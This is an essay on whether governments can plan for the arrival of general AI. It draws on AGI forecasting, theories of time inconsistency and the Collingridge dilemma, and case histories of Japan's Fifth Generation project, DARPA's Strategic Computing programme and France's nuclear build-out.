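# Can national governments plan for the transition from narrow to general AI?

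## What a national strategy for general AI would have to do

A national strategy for artificial intelligence (AI) sets out what a government wants from the technology, how it intends to get it, and how it will revise both as things change. Governments now face a transition from narrow AI, which does one task or a few, to general AI, which would do most of the work that people do for pay. Forecasters disagree widely about when general AI will arrive, so a strategy for the transition may have to run for decades and through several changes of government. Governments have kept up plans of that length before, for power stations and flood defences. But a dike changes little over the course of such a plan, while an AI model can fall behind its successors within months. A strategy for general AI therefore has to survive changes in the technology as well as changes of government.

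### Narrow and general AI

Narrow AI is built for one task or a limited set of tasks, such as playing chess, filtering spam or reading number plates. General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), does most economically valuable work at or above human level across many domains. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, uses almost exactly this definition, which resembles the one in the founding charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The definition does not specify which tasks count or how many of them make up "most".

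Other researchers define general AI differently. Some require systems to match the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task, while others require them to carry out nearly all AI research without people. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues score models on ten domains of human cognition, such as memory and reasoning, and gave OpenAI's GPT-4 27 per cent and its successor GPT-5 57 per cent. The choice of definition matters to planners because it changes the forecast dates. In one survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task fell 69 years before the median date for the full automation of labour. Regulators call today's models "general-purpose AI" because they can do many distinct tasks, but the term does not mean the same thing as general AI.

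Sarma and colleagues also separate three stages that people often conflate. First, a system with the capability exists, probably inside the company that developed it. Then firms and agencies build it into their products and routines. Finally, it measurably changes productivity, jobs or the balance of power between states. The gaps between stages can be long. American factories adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector, although software spreads faster than motors did. A labour ministry can wait for economic effects to appear, but a security agency can't, because a dangerous capability matters as soon as it exists.

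The transition is already under way. Current models write software, reason about scientific problems and produce images, all within one system. The RAND study is itself an example, since language models drafted most of the text while human researchers directed the work, checked it and removed errors, including citations to papers that did not exist. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, rates tasks by how long they would take a skilled person and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at the end of 2025, that length was nearly five hours, and newer models have gone well past it.

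How far such figures apply to ordinary work is disputed. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares them with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. Work inside those companies is messier than a test, and the tasks AI completes there are much shorter. At an 80 per cent success rate, OpenAI's internal figure also grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. The comparison uses little or no data from Anthropic, and 80 per cent is a stricter standard than 50 per cent. Still, the comparison is a good reason to expect general AI to arrive unevenly, task by task and office by office, with no single date on which a government could switch plans.

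### Strategy, forecast, budget and law

A strategy draws on forecasts, budgets and laws, but it also has to set out what the government wants and what would make the government change its mind. Forecasts estimate what will happen and when, budgets assign money, usually for a year or a few years, and laws define what people and agencies must or may not do.

A national strategy for general AI needs more than a forecast of when it will arrive, although much of the public argument is about dates. Sarma and colleagues treat forecasts as one input among several. An official and a venture capitalist who accept the same forecast may still act differently, because they weigh security risks against the benefits of innovation differently and work under different constraints. A minister who knows that an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening also still knows little about whether a given policy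 would reduce that chance to 10 per cent. Defence planners already prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely one is, because it is plausible and the consequences would be grave.

A budget or a law can be an equally poor substitute for a strategy. A government can fund computing centres without deciding what they are for. A law may regulate the AI systems that existed when parliament passed it but include no way to detect that they have changed. Sarma and colleagues call for flexibility (the ability to pursue different objectives), adaptiveness (the ability to respond to what nobody anticipated) and robustness to shocks. They warn that fixed investments, however sound, won't be enough if progress speeds up.

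### Electoral incentives

Preparing for general AI takes money and political effort now, and much of the benefit will fall to some later government. Disaster policy has a similar problem on a smaller scale. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared American disaster spending with election returns. They found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief money after a disaster but not for preparedness, although they estimated that a dollar of preparedness saved about $15 in later damage.

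Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, think that voters do care about prevention. In their national surveys, a large majority of Americans wanted more spent on prevention, even at the expense of relief, other programmes or lower taxes, and respondents favoured candidates who pursued it. Many brought up prevention before the interviewers had mentioned it. Prevention measures on real ballots passed about as often as other measures. Healy and Malhotra had counted votes without asking voters what they wanted, and Gilens and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation for the missing electoral reward: relief follows an event that fills the news, while few people hear about a strengthened levee. Officials then mistake the lack of reward for a lack of interest. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises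 a 2022 study which found that state legislators were more willing to spend on relief than on preparedness because they assumed voters felt the same way.

Both sets of findings can be true, because a voter may favour prevention when asked about it and still vote on other issues. Voters are therefore more likely to overlook a government's preparations for general AI than to oppose them. Inattention is easier to fix than hostility, but a minister still has little to gain from this work before the next election.

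### Time inconsistency

Even with far-sighted voters, a government could fail to carry out the best plan. Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that this can happen even when the government has the right goals, understands the effects of its actions and plans far ahead. Their example is a flood plain where the best outcome is that nobody builds houses, so the government announces that it will build no dams or levees to protect the area. If people believed this, they would live elsewhere. But they know that once houses are there, any sensible government will protect them, so they build, and the army's engineers then build the levees.

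This is time inconsistency: the promise that is best to make today is not the one that is best to keep tomorrow. A version with two periods makes the gap exact. Let π₁ and π₂ be the government's policy in each period, x₁ and x₂ what people and firms do, and S the value to society of the whole outcome. X₁ and X₂ describe how people's choices respond to policy, including policy they only expect. A government that chooses π₂ when the second period arrives takes x₁ as given, and picks the π₂ at which

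∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) = 0.

For the best plan as seen from the start, a further term belongs on the left-hand side:

(∂X₁/∂π₂) · [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)].

That term is the effect of tomorrow's policy on today's choices. In the flood plain example, it is the houses people build because they expect the government to protect them later. The two conditions agree only if early choices don't depend on later policy, or if those choices don't affect the outcome. Kydland and Prescott stress that the conditions can differ even when the later government isn't short-sighted. That government weighs the whole future correctly, but it has no reason to count how people's expectations of its policy shaped their earlier decisions. Patents raise the same problem. Once an invention exists, everyone gains if all may copy it freely, but a state that allowed this would soon have fewer inventions.

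Suppose a government announces that it will not allow any system above a certain level of capability into public use until the developer has shown that it is safe. Firms build such systems anyway, sell them abroad, and sign up hospitals and banks at home to use them once the government relaxes the rule. Enforcing the rule would then be very expensive, and the firms could count on that when they started building.

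The usual remedy is a commitment device, which is a law, fund or independent body that makes it harder for a later government to abandon a goal. Kydland and Prescott proposed simple rules, so that everyone can see when a government breaks them, and procedures that make the rules slow to change except in an emergency. They suggested, for example, that Congress legislate rules for monetary and fiscal policy that take effect only after a two-year delay.

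### The Collingridge dilemma

It makes sense for a government to bind its successors to a policy only if it knows which policy to choose, and with a new technology it often doesn't. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easy to change early on, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what should change. By the time the effects are clear, control is slow and costly. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells his example of the motor car. In 1908 engineers and lawmakers could easily have altered the car's design and use, but they could not have foreseen air pollution or the harm from lead in petrol. Now the harms are familiar, but so many other technologies have developed around the car that changing it means changing them too.

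Collingridge advised favouring decisions where people can find mistakes quickly and correct them cheaply. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, point out that later writers have neglected part of his advice, which was to keep several technical options open. Changing course is easier with many small units than with a few very large ones that need specialised and expensive infrastructure.

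Croy objects that nobody can work out early on how much it will cost to keep a technology easy to correct. No one in 1908, for example, could have estimated the cost of a network for monitoring air pollution. To decide how much to spend on flexibility, a planner needs some idea of how bad the mistakes will be, which is the kind of prediction Collingridge had ruled out. Croy settles for a weaker rule, that at least some of the paths people develop should be easy to correct. That seems right, and it is also more practical for a government, which can seldom choose the path of a whole technology but can often keep an alternative going.

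In practice, the dilemma has sometimes been less severe than its starkest form suggests. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* points to civil aviation and nuclear power, which have good safety records even though their complexity made accidents hard to predict. Control was strong enough to make up for weak knowledge because there were a limited number of facilities, competent operators, several layers of protection, and hardly anyone who opposed strict safety in principle. The article puts AI among the hardest cases because the term covers many different activities, so rules aimed at "AI" will catch some harmless uses and miss some dangerous ones. AI seems to belong partly to both groups, because a small number of companies train the most capable models, just as a small number build airliners, but the uses are scattered across the whole economy.

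AI leaves governments less time between acting too early and acting too late than earlier technologies did. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, discusses this problem, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may lock in a poor measure, while one that waits may leave people exposed to harm. The previous edition of the safety report came out in January 2025 and needed two updates before the year was over. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, long before anyone could have studied its effects. The pace of progress also changes. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a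 plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. A five-year plan made in 2024 would have been wrong about the speed of progress by its midpoint.

### Four questions for a long plan

Plans as different as a reactor programme and a flood law are comparable if one puts the same questions to each of them:

- Did the plan last?
- Could it change course on new evidence?
- Did the state control the means?
- Did it achieve what it was for?

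A plan has lasted if its goal and funding survived the government that adopted it. Keeping the title while changing the contents doesn't count. For a plan to have changed course, someone must have had the job of reviewing the evidence and the power to alter the plan in response; cancelling it isn't enough.

Control of the means depends partly on state capacity, which is the staff, knowledge, money and legal power a government has to carry out its decisions. It also depends on who owns the technology, and for AI that is mostly private firms. These firms also hold most of the facts a planner would need. Anthropic let METR examine internal data for its estimate, but had the right to withhold what was not public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Whether a programme achieves its aims is a separate question from whether it survives, because a programme can run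 for decades out of habit, and one that ends early may have done its work.

A national strategy for general AI would have to last and also be open to change, and these requirements conflict. Kydland and Prescott argue for rules that are hard to alter, since firms will not change what they do in response to a promise that a government can easily drop. Collingridge argues for decisions that are easy to correct, since the first ones will probably be wrong. Any rule that makes it harder for a later government to abandon the strategy when it loses interest also makes it harder to revise the strategy when it learns something new.

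Governments can partly reconcile commitment with flexibility. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* points out that a binding rule can set different responses to different circumstances beforehand. For AI, this means agreeing in advance on triggers, which are observable events or measured values that start a review or an action. Sarma and colleagues suggest one such event, AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own, after which planners would have to revise any assumption that general AI is far off. Xavier would add reviews every three or six months whether or not anything has happened, though he has not tested the scheme on a working institution.

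Such a rule covers only the circumstances its drafters foresaw, and it depends on the measurement continuing to indicate the same thing. Training compute, the amount of calculation used to produce a model, once seemed a reasonable proxy for what the model could do. Xavier notes that much of the recent progress has come from work on models after their main training and from letting them compute for longer before they answer, so a rule based only on training compute could miss the change it was meant to detect.

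## Two ten-year plans for machine intelligence: Japan and the United States in the 1980s

Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Systems project, begun in 1982, and the American Strategic Computing programme, begun in 1983, were ten-year government programmes to build intelligent machines. Planners in both countries thought that better chips, new kinds of computer and artificial intelligence software would soon combine to produce machines that could reason and understand speech. Neither programme produced such a machine. The Japanese went wrong by keeping to a technical choice they had made before the project began, while the Americans changed managers and methods so often that by the end they were working towards something else.

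### How Japan chose its target

The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), which ran Japan's industrial policy, came to the project with a good record. From 1976 to 1979 it paid half the costs of a research association in which rival electronics firms worked out how to make much denser chips. The target was clear, because news of IBM's plans had reached Japan in 1974. The ministry's official history, as summarised in *Outline of International Trade and Industry Policy (1980–2000)* (Kawamura and Takeda, 2014), attributes the association's success partly to that clear aim and partly to work the firms had already done. Japanese companies went on to lead the world in memory chips.

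By 1980 Japan had largely caught up in computing, and MITI wanted to move ahead, which was harder to plan. Ray (1993), in *Government-Sponsored Collaborative Research to Promote Information Technology*, points out that catching up had removed the "technological signposts" that used to help the ministry and industry agree on a project. MITI could no longer aim at IBM's next machine, so it had to guess what computers would be used for.

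MITI gave a committee the job of judging which computer technologies to pursue. *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) reprints an account by Koichi Furukawa, one of the project's researchers. Between 1979 and 1981, about a hundred specialists from universities, companies and government laboratories held well over a hundred meetings. They considered five technologies: computers that draw inferences from stored knowledge, machines for very large databases, powerful workstations, computers with distributed functions, and supercomputers for scientific calculation. By the end of 1980 they had settled on the project's objectives, with inference at the centre, and in October 1981 they presented the plan to an international conference. The name "fifth generation" came from the habit of numbering computer generations by their components, from vacuum tubes to dense chips,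 though the fifth would differ from the others in how it worked.

MITI kept a second option open, as Collingridge would have advised, but outside the Fifth Generation project. Kawamura and Takeda record a nine-year project on scientific supercomputers that began in 1981 and cost about 23 billion yen.

In 1982 the government and private firms set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) in Tokyo to do the work. ICOT's head, Kazuhiro Fuchi, began with three dozen researchers, according to Time's *The race is on to build fast, "intelligent" machines* (1983). The project later employed about 100 young engineers (Ishikawa, *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, 1993). Most were on loan from their companies for three years.

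### The bet on logic programming

In logic programming, the programmer writes down facts and rules, and the computer works out what follows from them, rather than following step-by-step instructions as it does in an ordinary program. Suppose the facts are that Anna is Ben's mother and Ben is Clara's father, and the rule is that a parent's mother is a grandmother. The computer can then find Clara's grandmother without instructions on how to look for her. Prolog, the best-known logic programming language, tries the rules in the order they appear and goes back to try another when one fails. Engineers rated machines built for logic programming in logical inferences per second, or LIPS, counting each use of a rule as one inference.

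With thousands of rules, the search takes a very long time, especially on a conventional computer, whose processor carries out one instruction after another. This design is named after the mathematician John von Neumann. But a computer can apply logical rules in largely any order, so in principle many processors could follow different rules, or work on different parts of the same question, at the same time. A computer that does this is called a parallel inference machine. ICOT's *Aim of the Project* sets out a plan to use logic programming to connect knowledge processing with parallel hardware, and to build a prototype by the end of the project to test the combination.

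The committee wanted a prototype with about a thousand processors, running at between 100 million and 1 billion LIPS. Warren, in *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, puts the best speed for Prolog at the time of the announcement at 40,000 LIPS, so even the lower target required a 2,500-fold increase. If a thousand processors shared the work perfectly, each would need to reach only 100,000 LIPS, two and a half times the existing record. The remaining thousandfold increase had to come from parallel processing, at a time when large parallel computers hardly existed.

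The planners divided the work into three stages. In the first, from 1982 to 1984, researchers developed basic technologies for about 8 billion yen. In the second, which ran to 1988, they built small and medium-sized subsystems for about 22 billion. The last stage, for the complete prototype, cost about 21 billion yen over three years. MITI then added a fourth year, at 3.6 billion, to evaluate and improve the system. The total was about 54 billion yen, which Ishikawa converts to $417 million.

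The government never set that money aside. Although the project had a ten-year goal, MITI had to negotiate its budget with the Ministry of Finance every year, and it secured funding eleven times. Time had reported in 1983 that the government had committed $450 million. At that year's exchange rate of about 240 yen to the dollar, this was roughly twice what the government eventually spent.

Within the plan, the researchers did change their choice of programming language. They began with Prolog, and designed a workstation and an operating system around it. When they turned to parallel machines, they found that Prolog could not describe processes that run at the same time. After studying languages by Keith Clark and Steve Gregory and by Ehud Shapiro, an ICOT researcher named Ueda designed a simpler one called GHC. In languages of this family, each rule has a condition, and as soon as one rule's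 condition holds, the machine commits to that rule and drops the others. Processors then have fewer alternatives to track, but the language loses Prolog's automatic search for a solution. ICOT built its main language, KL1, around GHC, and Furukawa calls GHC the most important achievement behind the project's success.

Warren thinks the change took the project away from its original idea. Programmers using KL1 had to specify which parts of a program should run in parallel, although the attraction of logic programming was that the computer could work this out itself. Warren has an interest in the argument because his own group was building a rival system that did so. But his objection is understandable, since the planners had promised a machine that would take over work from programmers, and KL1 left programmers with some of that work.

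By 1992 ICOT had its parallel inference machine, with an operating system written entirely in KL1 and trial applications in chip design, molecular biology, legal reasoning and theorem proving. Warren confirms that the machine passed 100 million logical inferences per second (LIPS), and he compares this to climbing Everest. He adds that an inference in KL1 does slightly less than one in Prolog, but the gain was still more than a thousandfold.

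### Overtaken by ordinary computers

The machine met its target but had almost no users. ICOT had designed its processors specially for logic programs, and commercial processors improved very quickly over the same ten years. According to Furukawa, the memory and the number of gates that fit on one chip quadrupled every three years, which amounts to about a hundredfold increase over ten years. ICOT benefited too. The central processor of its first workstation filled more than ten circuit boards, while a processor of the final machine fitted on one. But the makers of general-purpose computers had the same gains and could spread the cost of each new design over many more customers.

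Warren found that by the end of the project, the best commercial processors equalled or beat ICOT's workstations at running logic programs, which the workstations had been built to do. He thought existing commercial parallel computers might also come close to the parallel inference machine if someone moved ICOT's software onto them. For most of the project this was difficult, because the software ran properly only on ICOT's own hardware. After the main project ended, MITI paid for versions that would run on ordinary machines, as part of a two-year follow-on project that started in April 1993.

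Tick (1992), in *ICOT Evaluation Report*, is more forgiving about the hardware because building ICOT's machines gave Japanese companies experience of designing microprocessors, which they lacked in 1982. He concedes that they could presumably have gained it with a more conventional design. This weakens his defence, since special hardware took much of the project's effort. Warren would have spent more of it on software and applications, which had been the point of the original plan.

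Warren thinks MITI's framework prevented the changes of direction that basic research needs. It fixed the project's length, phases, milestones and the machines to be delivered, which suits the development of an industrial product. ICOT's *R&D History of the FGCS Project* describes a more flexible arrangement, in which researchers drew up the detailed plan for each stage at the end of the one before and the budget depended on what they had achieved. The two accounts are compatible. ICOT could change its methods, and the switch from Prolog to KL1 was a large change, but every stage was a step towards the same machine. Researchers finishing a stage therefore had good reason to ask how to build the next part, but very little reason to ask whether anyone would still want the machine.

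They also stayed with logic when another approach appeared. In *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, Treleaven (1992) defends the original choice of logic, arguing that there was no alternative in 1982. He estimates that neural networks, which learn from examples and now underlie nearly all advanced AI, were then at least seven years away. If he is right, they became a real option in about 1989, just as ICOT began its final stage. MITI did not adopt neural networks until its next programme, Real World Computing. Treleaven noticed that its plan was almost identical to the old one, with "logic" changed to "neural networks".

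An evaluator in *FGCS Assessment* (1992) considered a common purpose very useful because it gives everyone an objective and a way to measure progress. But the evaluator warned that it can also lead researchers to come close to an important problem and ignore it because it falls outside that purpose. The evaluator also thought ten years was a short time for basic research, and pointed out that work on parallel processing went back to the mid-1950s.

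### Was it a success?

ICOT invited foreign researchers to a workshop in June 1992 to evaluate the project, and most of them praised it. Shapiro (1992), in *Report*, compares the workshop to "well-orchestrated psychological warfare" by what he calls the "Logic Programming Mafia" against the two MITI officials who attended. Many speakers urged the ministry to extend ICOT, and Shapiro allows that they might all have agreed because they were right. But the evaluators were hardly neutral, since Treleaven had worked at ICOT, Tick had held a visiting grant there, and Warren hoped to collaborate with it. Their criticisms of the hardware are therefore stronger evidence than their praise.

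Overall, Warren judged the project "a considerable success". He thought that the first announcement had raised hopes no project could have met, and that ICOT's research was comparable to that of the best similar institutes in Europe and the United States. He worried that the work lacked continuity because researchers left after three years, but he also saw a benefit in their taking research experience back to Japanese industry. Tick, who had worked alongside them, thought this was the most overlooked result. The young engineers got to know people from rival firms and universities, an unusual number earned doctorates, and several changed employers at a time when Japanese companies still expected employees to stay for life.

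In Treleaven's view, the most valuable product was the plan. The Japanese had brought their leading experts together, gathered information from the best people worldwide, reached a consensus about the future and distributed the result to industry. He credits the launch with pushing Japanese companies into software, where they had been far behind, though it is hard to know how many would have moved anyway. MITI could reuse the plan with one technology swapped for another, so any value it had must have come from the meetings that produced it, not from its forecast.

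Economists writing a few years later evaluated the project as basic research. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, argue that critics who complain about the lack of commercial products have mistaken the project's aim, which was to do basic research for the benefit of the international community. They conclude that it succeeded by that standard, and that its offshoots even became able to operate without government money. Odagiri and colleagues (1997), in *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research*, agree that the project spread knowledge well. They also think that a temporary institute with borrowed staff made sense in a country where researchers seldom changed jobs, but they doubt that it can be a model for later projects.

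Whether Nakamura and Shibuya's defence holds depends on which of the project's aims one picks. Shapiro had written down the goals as he understood them in 1982. They included original research and national prestige, but the "ultimate goal" was to develop integrated systems, hardware and software, for the major computer applications of the next decade. ICOT did the research and earned some of the prestige, but the major applications of the 1990s ran on machines developed by others.

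### Imitators in Europe

Other governments reacted to the Japanese announcement long before ICOT had built anything, and Ray cites a count of some 20 national programmes that followed. Britain's was the five-year Alvey programme, which paid companies and universities to do research on information technology together. Ray took part in the official evaluation, which found that Alvey had met technical targets and created useful networks. But the government had justified Alvey largely as a way to make British industry more competitive. During the programme, British firms lost market share, and major ones passed wholly or partly into foreign ownership.

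Ray thinks Western governments overestimated the Japanese method and overlooked the conditions in which it had worked. In MITI's earlier schemes, rival firms cooperated for a limited time and generally kept their near-market work to themselves. Alvey's designers, by contrast, assumed companies would produce knowledge jointly and share it. Treleaven views the European programmes more favourably, because companies and universities there had previously had very little contact. Both may be right, since a programme can improve research without rescuing the firms meant to use it.

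### DARPA's pyramid

In the United States, the defence department took up the challenge through DARPA, its advanced research agency, which spent an extra $1 billion on computing between 1983 and 1993 in pursuit of machine intelligence. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) is the main history. DARPA commissioned the book and then withdrew the funding. The official responsible reasoned that a favourable history would look like a whitewash and that the agency's enemies would use an unfavourable one against it. Roland and Shiman never got full access to the files, and they found that even veterans of the programme disagreed about its goals.

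Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office and had earlier helped design the internet's basic protocols, planned the programme as a pyramid. The base was shared infrastructure, such as a service that made experimental chips for researchers. The layers above it were, in ascending order, microelectronics, computer architecture, artificial intelligence and machine intelligence. Advances would flow upwards, with new chips going into new computers that would run the new software. The finished machines would carry out ten billion instructions per second to see, hear, speak and think like a human.

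DARPA's managers meant to advance every layer together and make sure that the layers fitted, whereas most research agencies would have funded one problem at a time or supported a whole field without such coordination. This was the plan's main attraction, but it also made the plan fragile, because each layer depended on the one below. If each of the four lower layers had an independent 70 per cent chance of being ready when the next one needed it, the chance that all four would be ready was only 24 per cent.

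Even at the bottom of the pyramid, DARPA could not freely choose what to research. In *Computer technology*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, John Alic (2003) recalls that the defence secretary's office had given another programme a near-monopoly on research into silicon chips. Most observers thought this was why DARPA funded chips made of gallium arsenide, a more exotic material. The official reason was that these chips better withstand radiation from a nuclear explosion.

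Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, had to sell the pyramid, and Roland and Shiman call him the salesman and Kahn the visionary. Cooper tied the programme to President Reagan's military build-up and used the Fifth Generation project to appeal to worries in Congress about Japan. He and Kahn disagreed about how much to promise. Kahn wanted to strengthen the underlying technologies and let the uses follow, while Cooper wanted specific military applications with a timetable, because Congress and the armed services would pay for those.

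Cooper's approach prevailed. The Army would get an autonomous land vehicle, the Air Force a "pilot's associate" (a computer to advise fighter pilots), and the Navy software for managing battles. This gave each service a reason to support the programme. Alic notes that the services have little patience with research unless they can see it leading to a major weapon system, so Cooper may have had no choice. But by setting dates for these applications, DARPA had publicly forecast the results of research that nobody had done yet.

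The land vehicle, which the aerospace company Martin Marietta built and tested near Denver, shows what followed from this. It had to find the road with a camera, steer itself and, later, avoid obstacles and cross open country. Roland and Shiman title part of their account of it "The Tyranny of the Demonstration". Engineers who have to show progress on a fixed day do best to tune the vehicle to the demonstration road. That may produce a good demonstration, but it does little to help the vehicle work on unfamiliar roads.

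The pilot's associate and the Navy's software relied on expert systems, which are programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. DARPA hoped for a generic version that users could fill with the rules of any field. But Alic explains that such systems need a massive amount of common-sense knowledge, which nobody knew how to supply. Faster chips could not make up for the missing knowledge, so the layers of the pyramid did not connect at the most important point.

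### From machine intelligence to fast computers

The people who had agreed on the plan did not stay to carry it out. Cooper left in July 1985 and Kahn two months later. Over the next six years DARPA had five directors, one of them acting, who served 14 months on average. A new office replaced Kahn's computing office in 1986, and in 1991 two offices replaced it, one for computer systems and one for software and intelligent systems. ICOT, by contrast, kept most of its research leaders for the whole project.

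New managers brought new ways of running the programme. Alic quotes Roland and Shiman's count of "at least eight different attempts" to impose a management scheme. Any of them might have worked, given time, but research contracts take years to show results, and managers who stay for little more than a year can't learn much from the contracts they sign.

One part of the programme did well under these conditions. Steven Squires, who rose from programme manager to head of the office, wanted to connect many processors in parallel to make computers orders of magnitude faster. He distrusted great leaps and preferred to move research forward in small steps, developing several versions of related technologies and letting users combine them. The programme's best-known product became the Connection Machine, a massively parallel computer from the company Thinking Machines, which DARPA supported.

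Speed was also much easier to show than intelligence. Anyone could measure how many operations a machine carried out per second, and each new machine beat the last, but there was no agreed measure of how close an expert system had come to thought. A manager defending a budget could point to the faster computers, which helps explain why money and attention went to them.

After about 1990, DARPA's Strategic Computing was absorbed into High Performance Computing and Communications, a larger initiative shared by several agencies to develop supercomputers and networks for heavy calculation. The goal changed from machine intelligence to "grand challenges", but according to Roland and Shiman, the strategy and even the tactics stayed the same.

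Roland and Shiman write that the programme never achieved the machine intelligence it had promised. They also credit it with some remarkable technical successes, and describe managers who dropped the weak parts of the system and rebuilt it around the strong ones. Alic thinks it would be misleading to call the programme a failure. It mixed research with development, and its many aims changed as people learned more, so there are few ways to measure its results. Military systems also take 15 or 20 years to reach the field, and he was writing ten years after the programme ended. The internet's predecessor had grown for three decades before the public heard of it.

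This is fair to the technologies but too generous to the plan. If nobody can judge a programme until its benefits have had decades to appear, nobody can stop one either. The evidence Alic had was also not encouraging. About 90 per cent of Thinking Machines' parallel computers went to federal agencies or defence contractors, and the company went bankrupt. Alic criticises Roland and Shiman for not comparing the programme's budget with what DARPA and other agencies already spent on similar work. Without that comparison, it is hard to know what the extra billion dollars bought.

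Later events have improved the programme's reputation a little. Machine intelligence eventually came from parallel computing, once researchers used it to train large neural networks. Roland and Shiman mention that research on neural networks influenced Strategic Computing in the late 1980s but lost its prominence before the programme ended. The drift towards speed therefore took DARPA closer to the approach that worked than its expert systems had. This was luck, because its managers weren't aiming at neural networks, and the parallel chips that later made them practical were developed for the computer games market.

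### What the two programmes have in common

The Fifth Generation project lasted, but only the budget of Strategic Computing did. Neither program went through a change of ruling party. One party governed Japan throughout the project, although the prime minister changed five times, and Republicans held the American presidency until January 1993, by which time Strategic Computing had already lost its name. Turnover inside a single agency broke the continuity of the American plan, and a law binding the next government would not have prevented that.

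Neither government could control how computing developed outside the projects it funded. ICOT could design its own processors but had no influence over how fast everyone else's became. DARPA could buy parallel computers for government laboratories, but this did not create a commercial market for them. In the 1980s the pressure came from companies making ordinary computers for ordinary customers. With general AI, private firms are building the technology that the state wants to plan for, so developments outside a government programme are even more likely to make its plans outdated.

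Machines that think probably could not have been built on the hardware of the 1980s under any management, so it would be unfair to blame the managers for missing that goal. Those in Tokyo can be blamed for taking so long to face the evidence, and those in Washington for not staying long enough to collect much of it. In *Some Thoughts on the FGCS Project*, Stevens (1992) of Argonne National Laboratory gave advice that would have helped both groups. He wanted the leaders of large projects to keep a strong vision but to assess its direction and expect it to change. He also wanted evaluators who could tell a negative result from incompetence. Researchers who fear that a negative result will count as failure have a strong reason to keep building what they promised.

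A trigger like those described in the first section could have supplied some of this. In 1982, MITI could have decided that someone outside ICOT would run the same logic programs on the best commercial computer at the end of each stage, and that ICOT would stop designing processors once it lost its lead. Warren recommended comparisons with the best conventional alternatives, but only in 1992, when the machines already existed. DARPA's managers changed course readily, so they needed a different safeguard. They could have agreed not to drop machine intelligence as the goal without recording the decision and the evidence for it. Instead, DARPA gradually dropped the goal over several reorganisations, and MITI kept building its special machines until the plan ended.

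## France's nuclear power programme since 1974

In 1974 the French government set out to replace imported oil with nuclear power, and by 2000 the country had 58 reactors that supplied nearly 80 per cent of its electricity. The programme survived a change of ruling party, which neither of the 1980s computing programmes had to face, and it produced the promised reactors. France began with an American reactor design that already worked and built it many times. Its engineers did much worse when they moved on to their own designs.

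### An American design

Two state bodies disagreed about which reactor France should build. Électricité de France (EDF), the nationalised electricity company, wanted cheap and reliable power. The Commissariat à l'énergie atomique (CEA), the atomic energy commission, ran nuclear research and the weapons programme, and promoted a French reactor that used natural uranium, graphite and gas cooling. By 1969 France had only three commercial reactors of this type, although it had spent more than 100 billion francs (in 1998 money) on nuclear research.

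EDF preferred the pressurised water reactor, in which water under high pressure carries heat away from the core. The American company Westinghouse licensed the design. *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000* (Grubler, 2009) describes how EDF got its way in 1970, after President de Gaulle had left office and official hostility to American technology had eased. EDF and its opponents settled the matter in PEON, a commission of the main organisations in French nuclear power. EDF also ordered two reactors of a rival American type to keep its suppliers competing, but by 1976 it had standardised on Westinghouse's design.

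Collingridge would have advised EDF to keep the second type of reactor going. EDF was able to drop it because the first French reactors followed a plant that Westinghouse had designed for an American utility, so much of the trial and error had taken place elsewhere. I'MTech's *A New Nuclear Plan for France* points out that EDF and the CEA also had twenty years' experience of building reactors.

### The Messmer plan

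When oil prices soared at the end of 1973, France relied on imported oil for 70 per cent of its energy needs, according to Works in Progress' *Liberté, égalité, radioactivité*, whereas Britain and West Germany had plenty of coal. France's energy officials had already agreed among themselves on a large reactor programme, so the government had a plan ready. Prime Minister Pierre Messmer announced that EDF would order about 13 gigawatts (GW) of reactors within two years, more than four times the nuclear capacity France then had.

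Neither parliament nor the public had much say in the programme. Most of the influential people belonged to two corps of state engineers, a few hundred graduates of the same elite schools who moved between the ministries, EDF and the CEA. PEON made the main choices and the government endorsed them afterwards. *Plea for Moratorium* (1975), a newspaper report, describes scientists and left-wing politicians who asked for a pause so that the country could think the matter over, but they didn't get one. Grubler writes that the protests subsided after some demonstrations turned violent and it became clear that nothing would change the policy.

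The state reorganised the suppliers too, until one company, Framatome, made the reactors and another, Alsthom, the turbines. EDF managed the building sites with its own engineers and was strict about repetition. Its head, Marcel Boiteux, recalled what he told engineers who came to him with improvements: "put it on file, this will be for the next series". Grubler's figures for each series show how well this worked, and for how long:

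| Series | Design | Reactors | Size (megawatts) | Built | Average building time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP0 | Westinghouse licence | 6 | 900 | 1971–79 | 63 months |
| CP1 | As CP0 | 18 | 900 | 1974–85 | 65 months |
| CP2 | As CP1 | 10 | 900 | 1976–87 | 67 months |
| P4 | Larger Westinghouse licence | 8 | 1,300 | 1977–86 | 78 months |
| P'4 | French adaptation of P4 | 12 | 1,300 | 1979–93 | 90 months |
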